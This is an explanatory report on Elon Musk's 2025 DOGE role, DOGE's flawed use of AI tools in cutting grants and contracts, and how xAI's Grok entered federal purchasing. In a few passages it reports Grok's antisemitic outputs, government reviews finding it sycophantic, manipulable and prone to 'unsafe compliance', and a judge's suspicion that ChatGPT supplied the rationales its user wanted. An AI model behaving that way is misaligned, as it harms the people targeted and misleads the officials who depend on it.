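# Elon Musk's 2025 government role and xAI's federal AI dealings

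## Musk's government post and the dispute over his two roles

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, advised President Donald Trump from January to May 2025. He was also the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary White House initiative to cut spending and modernise federal technology. Throughout those months he owned xAI, which makes AI models and began selling them to the federal government soon afterwards. Members of Congress, ethics lawyers and the administration have argued ever since over whether he used the government post to help the company.

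Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has since merged it into SpaceX. xAI's main product is Grok, which is both a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. Grok competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and has a ready audience on Musk's social network X.

### What DOGE was

Trump created DOGE on January 20, 2025 with Executive Order 14158, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). Despite its name, DOGE was never a department, which only Congress can create. Trump renamed an existing White House technology unit, the United States Digital Service, as the United States DOGE Service. Inside it he set up a temporary organisation that was due to close on July 4, 2026. An administrator reporting to the White House chief of staff was to head the organisation.

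Most of the work happened in the agencies. Each agency head had to form a DOGE Team of at least four people, typically a lead, an engineer, a human-resources specialist and a lawyer. The agency head chose the members after consulting the DOGE administrator, and the team lead coordinated with the central office and advised the agency head. The agencies therefore formally kept the power to decide, but they had to give the central office "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", along with software and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The temporary organisation closed on schedule in July 2026.

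The order does not name Musk. Trump had announced in November 2024 that Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy would lead the effort, and Ramaswamy withdrew on inauguration day, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Government Efficiency*. Musk announced his exit on May 28, 2025, and left on May 30 after a joint press conference with Trump in the Oval Office.

The goodwill between Musk and Trump lasted less than a week. In early June Musk attacked the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that Trump was pushing through Congress, and Trump threatened to end the federal contracts of Musk's companies. xAI still won its Pentagon contract in July, weeks after the public quarrel, which makes it harder to explain the contract simply as favouritism.

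### Who was in charge

In February 2025, New Mexico and thirteen other states sued, arguing that Musk wielded the powers of a senior officer without the Senate confirmation that the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. Joshua Fisher, director of the White House Office of Administration, responded under penalty of perjury in the *Declaration of Joshua Fisher* (Fisher, 2025). He described Musk as a senior adviser in the White House Office, which is separate from DOGE, and said Musk was neither DOGE's administrator nor its employee. According to Fisher, Musk could advise Trump and pass on Trump's directives but had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself".

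Fisher did not say who the administrator was. A week later, a federal judge asked a Justice Department lawyer the same question, and the lawyer said he did not know. The White House then named Amy Gleason as acting administrator.

Trump gave a different account on March 4, about a week after the White House had named Gleason, when he told a joint session of Congress that Musk headed DOGE. Two weeks later, Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal court in Maryland reached a conclusion closer to Trump's account than to Fisher's, finding that Musk was DOGE's de facto leader and had probably needed Senate confirmation. He was ruling in a suit by 26 employees and contractors of USAID, the foreign-aid agency that the administration was dismantling, and he ordered the government to restore the workers' access to their systems.

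That finding was provisional. On March 28, an appeals panel suspended the order based on it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk*. The panel thought it more likely that Musk had acted as an adviser carrying out the president's policy.

The accounts conflict less than they appear to. A person who speaks for the president can get an agency to act without having any authority over it, and Fisher's declaration leaves room for that. A record of who gave each order would settle the matter, but there may be none for some of the USAID decisions. Chuang wrote in February 2026 that the government had "effectively acknowledged" that the orders to close the agency's headquarters and website were given orally, with nothing on paper. He therefore allowed the plaintiffs to question Musk under oath.

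On March 4, in *In re Elon Musk* (2026), Judges Quattlebaum and Niemeyer of the Fourth Circuit appeals court blocked the deposition. They held that the plaintiffs first had to try lower-ranking officials and the other ordinary ways of getting evidence, but they left open a later attempt. Judge Gregory dissented, pointing out that the plaintiffs already had more than 2,500 pages of documents and four depositions, none of which answered the question.

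Other suits have challenged Musk's authority, but there is no known final judgment on what authority he had. The states dropped their suit in December 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Musk Appointment/authority*, although part of it had survived the government's motion to dismiss. Four nonprofit groups are still pressing a similar claim. Foretek (2026) reported in *Judge Allows Some Claims Against DOGE To Proceed* that a judge in Washington let them argue that Musk and DOGE violated the Appointments Clause, but dismissed several of their other claims. A ruling at that stage decides only whether the groups have described a valid legal wrong, so it establishes no facts about Musk.

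On October 13, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a related case about DOGE's records, as Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court will hear the Trump administration's argument that DOGE is exempt*. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, wants the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies but exempts bodies that only advise the president. The administration says DOGE was only an advisory body. The group replies that DOGE was "wielding enormous independent authority across the federal government", citing Trump's own statements as evidence. Two lower courts agreed with the group.

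The justices may not decide whether the Act applies to DOGE. In its petition, the U.S. DOGE Service (2026) asked them whether a court may order broad discovery, including a deposition of DOGE's head, just to find out whether it does. A ruling on that question alone would leave DOGE's status open and could delay for some time any access to the files most likely to show who decided what in early 2025.

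### What the ethics rules required of Musk

Musk's formal status also determined how much of his business life he could keep. He was a special government employee. HuffPost's *Trump Ally Elon Musk Is Not Actually In Charge Of DOGE* quotes the Justice Department's definition of that status as someone whose government service should not exceed 130 days in any one year. May 30 was 130 calendar days after the inauguration, but the limit applies to days of service, so Musk had not necessarily reached it by then.

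The special government employee category exists so that the government can use outside experts without making them give up their careers. Such an official may keep running a company, holding its shares and drawing its salary, but may not use the post, or non-public information learned in it, for private gain. Some of the criminal ethics laws apply less strictly to special government employees, but the main one, the conflict-of-interest statute (18 U.S.C. § 208), covers them as it covers regular officials.

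A violation of that statute has several elements, and a prosecutor must prove each:

- The official took part in a government matter personally, either directly or by actively supervising a subordinate who did.
- The participation was substantial, meaning that it had some significance for the outcome.
- It was a "particular matter", such as a contract, an investigation or a rule for one industry. A general policy of modernising government computers would be too broad.
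- The official knew that the matter would affect his own finances, or those of certain others, including his spouse and any organisation in which he serves as an officer or director.

An official can escape the prohibition by obtaining a written waiver beforehand.

A person can participate in a matter under § 208 without having the power to decide it, because Congress listed recommendations and "the rendering of advice" among the ways of taking part. An adviser who urged an agency to buy Grok could therefore break the law without having any authority. Fisher's account of Musk's job is a good answer to the Appointments Clause claim but a poor answer to a § 208 charge. The statute is narrower than much of the public criticism, however. If Musk led DOGE, owned xAI and profited from a contract that other people awarded, he committed no offence under § 208 unless he took part in that contract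 himself.

### Three views of the double role

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the critics' case in a September 2025 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, after the Pentagon had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Her office summarized the letter in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025). Warren noted that Musk had access to sensitive data on contracting, national security and personnel while in government, and questioned whether he had then received "inappropriate or undue consideration" for the award. She also saw no sign that the contract limited what he could do with data about national security or his competitors. She thought Grok was unsuitable for the purpose because it had recently produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

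This argument is strongest where it does not depend on a crime. An AI company owner who has seen what the government buys, and what his rivals charge for it, still has that knowledge after he leaves. Ethics lawyers have focused more on § 208 and on the possibility that Musk or his staff steered agencies towards Grok. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, has pressed the government to keep Grok out of federal agencies.

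Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk during his government service, and whether it had gone through a "DOGE review". A case under the statute would need those facts, but her letter did not supply them.

The administration and xAI both say that the agencies made the decisions. The administration's lawyers have made the same argument about DOGE generally. In the USAID case, as Judge Gregory summarised their position in *In re Elon Musk*, they argued that "other duly appointed officials" had carried out the actions that the plaintiffs blamed on Musk. The defence is somewhat stronger for AI, because the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts with the same $200 million ceiling, which makes it hard to argue that it favoured xAI. Defenders add that the government badly needed the technology. This argument fits Trump's stated purpose for DOGE, "modernizing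 Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity".

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in February 2025 that Musk would excuse himself if a conflict of interest arose. That left Musk to judge first whether he had a conflict. A defence that rests on who decided what is also harder to support if some of the important instructions left no written record, as in the USAID case.

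A third group wants the government to use more AI but thought DOGE was going about it the wrong way. On April 16, 2025, 48 House Democrats wrote to Russell Vought, the White House budget director (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2025). They supported AI in government so long as it complied with existing law on data security and purchasing, but feared that DOGE's conduct had "the potential to undermine successful and appropriate AI adoption". They also objected to a reported Grok-based assistant for DOGE staff that a staff member with a second job at SpaceX had put on his own website.

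The letter is most persuasive on procedure, which takes up much of it. The members pointed out that Vought's office had issued new AI rules that same month, and that these still discouraged using non-public government data to train commercial models. They could therefore hold DOGE to the administration's standards as well as President Biden's. They asked Vought to stop any use of AI systems without formal security approval, and to keep AI out of decisions to dismiss civil servants.

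The members shared Warren's concern about self-dealing. Three months before the Pentagon contract, they warned that "the conflicts of interest become exponentially worse if Musk pursues further contracts". Like her, they had little direct evidence. Their account of DOGE's actions came almost entirely from press reports, and in the first of their eleven questions to Vought they asked whether DOGE or the administration had used xAI's models at all.

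### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is mostly about what happened. Nobody involved defends an official who directs public money to his own company, and hardly anyone objects to federal employees using AI at all. People disagree about which AI systems DOGE's staff ran, what government data they put in, and whether they did it competently and legally. They also disagree about whether xAI won its federal business for Grok on merit or because of who owned the company.

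On January 21, 2025, Trump appeared at the White House with the backers of Stargate, a data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX with a stated goal of $500 billion. Musk, who was both Trump's adviser and a competitor of OpenAI, promptly wrote on X that the backers did not have the money. Whether this was a fair warning about an unreliable promise or an attack on a competitor depends largely on whether he was right.

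## Did DOGE use AI competently and lawfully?

The best evidence on how DOGE used AI comes from a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants. The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained DOGE's emails and spreadsheets and questioned its staff under oath. DOGE had used ChatGPT to help justify the cancellations, which a federal judge ruled unlawful in May 2026. The evidence on its other tools is weaker. The engineer who wrote a program for screening contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs has talked about it openly, but most of what is known about DOGE and Grok comes from unnamed sources.

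### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and teaching. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, were cancelled within three days, the largest mass cancellation in the agency's history. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed how the cancellations happened in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

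In January Trump ordered agencies to end their support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH's own staff did the first review, rating each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to those subjects.

Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, run a grant programme or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and made lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted in his deposition that these labels were subjective.

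Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked as not applicable, and ran their descriptions through ChatGPT. There were 1,162 descriptions, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, a plaintiff that has published the court exhibits (ACLS 2026). Fox's prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no, followed by an explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. According to ACLS, Fox simply marked as DEI all the grants that NEH staff had flagged.

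Because the question included "at all" and didn't define DEI, ChatGPT could answer yes for almost any project about people or their past. One grant was for restoring the oldest surviving Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because the project celebrated the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. Another grant paid for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. For that one, ChatGPT just summarised the project and added "#DEI".

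McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had detected what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to match. That is a guess, and the prompt alone explains much of the trouble. A better model would probably have avoided the plastics error, but it would still have had to infer what Fox meant by DEI.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers and the staff ratings in spreadsheets that gave each grant a yes or no and a "DEI Rationale". He sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, without telling him that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. On March 31 Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the line was a tactic to hurry McDonald.

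McDonald objected the next day. He asked Fox to spare any project whose rationale clearly showed it was unrelated to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE staff drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the agency. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

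It is hard to say how many grants DOGE cancelled because of ChatGPT's answers. McMahon counted 1,057 that DOGE ended solely because of a DEI label, but the cancellation lists included about 1,477, so DOGE cancelled roughly 400 for other reasons. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate", so DOGE might well have cancelled most of the grants without ChatGPT, in which case ChatGPT mainly provided written justification.

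### The ruling and the appeal

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The first was that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to make grants, but the chairperson must first hear from a council that includes 26 private citizens. The law also sets out what the chairperson may do if a recipient misuses a grant, and it gives DOGE no role.

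The government replied that McDonald had made the final decisions, and he testified that he had. McMahon did not believe this, given McDonald's email and his inability to explain why some grants had survived. The government had also weakened its own position in the separate case about DOGE's records by telling the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", because an advisory body cannot cancel another agency's grants over the objections of that agency's head.

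McMahon's second ground was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Justice Department argued that the government need not pay for speech it dislikes. She accepted that Congress may limit what a programme funds, but found that it had put no limit on DEI here and had instead told the NEH to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture. She concluded that DOGE had taken money away from private speakers because of their presumed views.

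On this reasoning, whether ChatGPT had classified a grant sensibly did not matter. One of the cancelled grants was for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. Fox defended that classification under oath, calling the project "inherently related to DEI", and McMahon treated his answer as further evidence of discrimination.

The third ground was equal protection. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, DOGE had sorted projects by race, sex, religion and similar traits, with no rational connection to a legitimate government interest. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, notes in its case summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, that DOGE's keyword searches did not include "white" or "heterosexual".

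The government also suggested that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called those answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and then blames the AI that wrote it.

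Her reasoning does not bar an agency from using AI to review grants. An employee who had applied Fox's test by hand would have broken the same laws. ChatGPT did allow two people with no background in the humanities to produce, in about three weeks, written reasons for cancelling hundreds of projects.

The public might never have learned of ChatGPT's role without the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and wrongly presented them as the complete file. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to search properly.

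She decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts, so her findings are firmer than Judge Chuang's provisional view that Musk led DOGE. She ordered the government to rescind every termination notice and restore the grants, and certified a class of about 1,400 recipients, according to the Authors Guild, another plaintiff.

The government appealed on July 6, 2026, and the case is now before the Second Circuit appeals court in New York. ACLS and its fellow plaintiffs have a separate appeal there over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. The court may disagree with McMahon about the law or about her power to hear the case. It is less likely to reject the account of what Fox did, which rests on his own testimony and files.

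### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and DOGE sent the VA Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. ProPublica, which examined his code and interviewed him, reported in June 2025 that he started on March 17 and wrote a tool to screen contracts the next day. Lavingia said nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in the time allowed.

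Lavingia's program sent text from each contract to an AI model with instructions to summarise the contract, find its value and decide whether it was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. The model was an older one, apparently from OpenAI, that the VA already had under contract. To stay within the model's limits, Lavingia had the program send only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words.

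The main test was whether a contract was "directly supporting patient care". Lavingia and the model both lacked the knowledge of running hospitals needed to apply it, and ProPublica found that the instructions were also unclear and contradictory. The tool marked a contract for internet service as "munchable", although a hospital system needs internet access.

The tool also could not reliably read contract prices. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000, according to the version of the investigation that Truthout republished. Such errors make small contracts look like large targets for savings. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts in total, according to *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, a webinar page from GIJN, an association of investigative journalists.

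There is much less evidence about what the VA did with the results. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, praised DOGE's work and called the review a "commonsense precedent". According to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, he said that 76,000 contracts were under review and that VA employees checked each one several times before any cancellation. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall. ProPublica matched at least two dozen of those to the tool's list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

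A match does not prove that the tool caused the cancellation, since VA staff may have had their own reasons. If their reviews were as thorough as Kasperowicz said, they may have caught most of the errors. But nobody has tested that claim under oath, and the NEH case is a reason for caution because the government said there too that the agency had made the decisions.

Lavingia defended the tool only as a first pass, telling ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their effect on veterans, ProPublica reported. The senators were also worried about the use of AI.

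### The tool for choosing regulations to repeal

The Washington Post reported in July 2025, based on internal documents and accounts from officials, that DOGE had built an AI tool to pick out federal regulations for repeal. DOGE planned to run about 200,000 rules through the tool, find those that no law required, and get rid of roughly half of all federal regulation by January 2026. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules, and DOGE credited it in slides with all the deregulation work at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It is unclear which company's model the tool ran on.

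A housing department employee told the Post that the tool had misread the law in several places. The VA tool had the same weakness, but this tool's task was harder because lawyers often disagree about whether a statute requires a rule. A White House spokesman said the administration was exploring all options and had not approved any single plan.

An agency normally has to publish a proposed repeal and take comments before it can drop a rule, so errors in this tool had less immediate effect than errors in a list of grants. The report also appeared two months after Musk left. Engineers DOGE hired during his tenure built the tool, but its use that summer is weak evidence of what he did in office.

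### Grok

None of this involved Musk's own product, Grok. The easiest evidence to check that DOGE used Grok is an AI assistant on a staff member's own website. House Democrats complained about the assistant, which reportedly ran on xAI's Grok-2 model, in an April 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Don Beyer. They relied on a TechCrunch article. Putting the assistant on a personal site was careless at best, but it is not known how many people used it or whether anyone gave it government data.

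The same letter included a report that DOGE was using a chatbot called GSAi to analyse contract and purchasing data at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. GSAi ran on models from Anthropic and Meta, both competitors of xAI.

In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* cited one person with direct knowledge who said DOGE had "heavily" deployed Grok in its cost-cutting work. Reuters could not establish how DOGE was using it. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond.

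The Reuters article was mainly about surveillance. Two people said that Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had warned managers that DOGE was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in staff communications, including on Microsoft Teams. A third person had heard much the same. All three were passing on what officials had told EPA staff, and Reuters could not confirm that any monitoring took place. The appointees may have been describing a real system or trying to frighten people. The EPA said afterwards that it was not using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE", which did not directly address surveillance. Nobody identified the AI model, so there is no good reason to assume it was Grok.

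In May, three people told Reuters that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok to analyse government data (*Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns*). They said DOGE staff used a customised version to answer questions and prepare reports. Reuters could not find out what data the staff had given it. Two people also said that DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, although the department had not approved it. A department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees towards any particular product.

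Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Reuters that Musk may have broken the criminal conflict-of-interest statute if he was directly involved in decisions to use Grok. If DOGE staff promoted Grok without his involvement, perhaps to please him, Painter thought it would look like self-dealing and the White House should stop it, but it would not be a crime under that statute.

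Painter's second possibility is easy to believe, since DOGE's staff admired Musk and some also worked for him. It would have helped xAI about as much as an order from Musk, which is one reason the legal distinction does not much reassure critics. The claim that DOGE used Grok is worth taking seriously because four anonymous accounts in two articles support it. None of them includes an instruction from Musk, and there is no public record of him ordering anyone in government to use Grok.

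The proven failure is also some evidence against the idea that DOGE used AI mainly to promote Musk's company. Fox used ChatGPT, which is made by OpenAI, a company Musk was suing at the time. DOGE's staff seem to have used whichever model was available and trusted it too much. Some of them may still have favoured Grok elsewhere, but the evidence for that would be in DOGE's messages and usage logs, which the government has so far withheld from the public.

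## Did xAI win its federal contracts on merit or through favour?

xAI won its main federal deals after Musk had left the government, and on much the same terms as its competitors. The best evidence of favour is a leaked email from August 2025, in which a senior purchasing official told staff to put Grok back in the government's catalogue because the White House wanted it there. The case that Grok earned its place on quality is weak too, since some of the government's own reviewers had serious doubts about it.

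### From the first meeting to the White House email

On June 4, 2025, five days after Musk's last day in government, xAI representatives met staff of the General Services Administration (GSA), the central purchasing agency. Musk did not attend, according to a source in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. GSA seems to have approved xAI's terms by June 26, the date on a service agreement that FedScoop found on the website of Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government. Musk and Trump had publicly fallen out by then.

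The agreement mentioned the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-approved products and prices from which any agency can buy. A listing does not guarantee sales, but it saves each agency from negotiating its own terms.

In early July, Grok posted the antisemitic messages on X that Warren later cited. It praised Hitler and made conspiratorial remarks about people with Jewish surnames. Someone had apparently told Grok not to shy away from certain claims by adding a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. xAI apologised and blamed a code update, and the line later disappeared.

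Days after the apology, on July 14, xAI launched Grok for Government, a set of Grok products for US government customers. It announced at the same time that any federal agency could now buy its products and that it had won its Pentagon contract, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. The government could spend up to $200 million under the contract, but the Pentagon had not promised to spend any particular amount. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that xAI and the three competitors with matching contracts were to develop AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, but that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

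In August, GSA made deals with OpenAI and Anthropic and opened USAi, a platform where federal employees can try different models. Grok was not among them. xAI's products also disappeared from Carahsoft's federal listings. Wired reported that GSA had planned a similar deal with xAI and dropped it, and two of Wired's sources believed the antisemitic posts were the reason. GSA said that it was "engaging all companies equally" and that a missing model had not necessarily been rejected.

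Later that month Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, emailed his staff: "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH." He wanted all the previously listed products restored, Grok 3 and Grok 4, and asked someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. Wired obtained the emails, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* summarised them. By the end of the following week both models were on sale on GSA's online marketplace.

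It is unclear from the email who at the White House gave the instruction, or why. The word "back" implies that the White House was restoring a listing xAI had recently held. How bad that looks depends on why GSA had dropped Grok. The White House overrode the agency's judgement of the product if the reason was the July posts, but was undoing a punishment if the reason was Trump's anger with Musk. The July posts are the better-supported explanation, although Wired's two sources were only saying what they believed.

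### The 42-cent deal

On September 25, 2025, GSA announced a wider agreement with xAI under OneGov, its programme for negotiating one price with a technology supplier for all agencies. Each agency can use Grok 4 and a cheaper version, Grok 4 Fast, for a total of 42 cents over 18 months, until March 2027. xAI also promised training and engineers to help agencies set up Grok.

If a hundred agencies signed up, xAI would take in $42, less than an hour's pay for one of those engineers. The deal is worth having because it may lead to larger sales. It includes an "upgrade path" to enterprise subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits. These are designed to meet FedRAMP and the Impact Levels, the civilian and military systems for certifying that a cloud service is secure enough for a given kind of data. An agency that wanted to use Grok heavily, or with sensitive data, would probably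 need one of these subscriptions, which the 42-cent price does not include.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies federal AI use at the Brookings Institution, told Reuters that such prices are meant to get employees to the point where they "can't imagine doing their jobs without generative AI". FedScoop's sources said in August that companies with these deals might also benefit from faster FedRAMP certification, which GSA was considering.

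Other AI companies struck similar deals. OpenAI and Anthropic charge each agency $1 a year, and Google, Microsoft and Meta charge less than a dollar, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. Over 18 months, a hundred agencies would pay a total of $150 at OpenAI's rate, $108 more than they would for Grok. But xAI did get the longest term of any OneGov AI deal up to then, which gave it more time to win users before the low price expired.

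### What the safety reviews found

A GSA official told FedScoop in September 2025 that the agency's AI safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4. The team tried to reproduce the July behaviour and find its cause, and tested the models for systematic bias. The GSA chief data officer's office then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines.

In August, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the evaluation of Grok as unfinished, and Gruenbaum's email followed within weeks. Whitman was talking about admission to USAi, which is separate from the catalogue, so GSA may not have skipped any required step. But agencies could buy both models almost a month before GSA announced that one of them had passed.

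In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that a GSA team studying AI had sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety failures. The team said the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to go along with harmful requests when nobody had added extra protections. According to Wilkins's summary of the Journal's reporting, *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, GSA also considered Grok sycophantic and easy to manipulate, and the concerns reached the agency's head, Ed Forst.

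The National Security Agency (NSA) had found in a classified review that Grok posed security concerns that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the Journal that it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

These reviews covered different versions of Grok. The NSA did its review in November 2024, before xAI had released Grok 3 or Grok 4, so its findings are weak evidence about the model that GSA put on sale. The critical GSA report is more relevant, and may well have covered Grok 4, which agencies could already buy. Even then, it would not flatly contradict GSA's September decision that Grok 4 was acceptable within certain guidelines, because the report described what Grok did without safeguards. Together, the two findings suggest that an agency needs to add its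 own protections before giving Grok to staff.

Almost all of this, including GSA's account of its own tests, comes from unnamed people. But the Journal quoted from the critical report, and Gruenbaum did not dispute it. He replied that GSA had reviewed xAI's models rigorously, had "followed established procedures" and would keep Grok on the schedule. Musk and xAI did not answer the Journal's questions.

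GSA was more cautious on its own platform, USAi. In February 2026 it was offering Grok to every federal agency but keeping it off USAi, largely over safety, the Journal's sources said. Officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site, and it appeared there even though the site offered no xAI model. In November 2026 the text on USAi still named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as suppliers and left out xAI, although that wording may be out of date.

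### Grok at the Pentagon

On January 12, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at a SpaceX site in Texas that Grok would go live on the Pentagon's network that month. Shortly before the announcement, users had been making sexualised deepfake images of real people with Grok, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked it, as Michigan Public reported in *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*. xAI responded by restricting image generation and editing to paying users.

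In February the Pentagon agreed to let Grok run on classified systems. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose. That could plausibly explain the agreement without Musk's connections, but it does not show that Grok was the better model. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Journal that Grok and Claude were not "peers in performance" on everything the military needs.

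Some Pentagon staff had also objected to Grok. Matthew Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, resigned that month, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources. His team had earlier questioned in memos whether Grok met the government's ethical standards. Officials did find Grok well suited to one military use, playing the enemy in war games.

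Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on March 15 asking for a copy of the classified agreement and for all the department's communications with Musk about it. She also asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual testing, and what it had done about the concerns at GSA and the NSA. These are better questions than the ones about Grok's offensive posts, which are merely embarrassing, because a chatbot that an enemy can manipulate could mislead the officers who rely on it.

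Satter and Alper reported that by May xAI was one of seven companies with models on the classified networks. Most military staff got Grok later, through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal to commercial AI models. The portal had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It added Grok on August 31, 2026, seven months later than Hegseth had promised and on the same day as ChatGPT. The Pentagon's news service confirmed both additions (Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

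The portal lists the supplier as Starshield AI, after the brand SpaceX uses for its military business. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon cleared Grok at Impact Level 5, its highest level for sensitive unclassified data. An Impact Level certifies the security of the environment in which a model runs, so it does not address the complaint that the model itself is too compliant.

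### How much agencies use it

Civilian agencies have shown little interest in Grok. Satter and Alper reviewed the government's 2025 inventory of its AI uses and found more than 400 entries that named a supplier. Three of these involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for OpenAI's models (including Microsoft's Copilot), 33 for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 26 for Anthropic.

Federal agencies used Grok in modest ways. Staff at the personnel office and the health department used it to write first drafts and social media posts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission were only testing it.

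The inventory probably understates Grok's use a little. Many entries left out the supplier, national security uses are mostly missing, and the 42-cent deal was only three months old when 2025 ended. But Reuters' reporting from inside the government in 2026 was also unfavourable to xAI. A Pentagon source said that many staff preferred other companies' tools. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for a high-level FedRAMP certification, yet three of its technology staff did not know of anyone there using Grok. In April, xAI also lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok did not meet the requirements, according to one person familiar with the matter. xAI did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

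Grok's most visible government role began on September 29, 2026, when the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions from about 29,000 government websites. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, told CNBC that Gemini and Grok power it (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). Google confirmed its own part. The site does not prominently say which models it uses (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*), so the evidence for Grok's role is mainly Gebbia's statement. His position makes him a good source, but he did not say how much of the work Grok does.

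### Weighing favour against equal treatment

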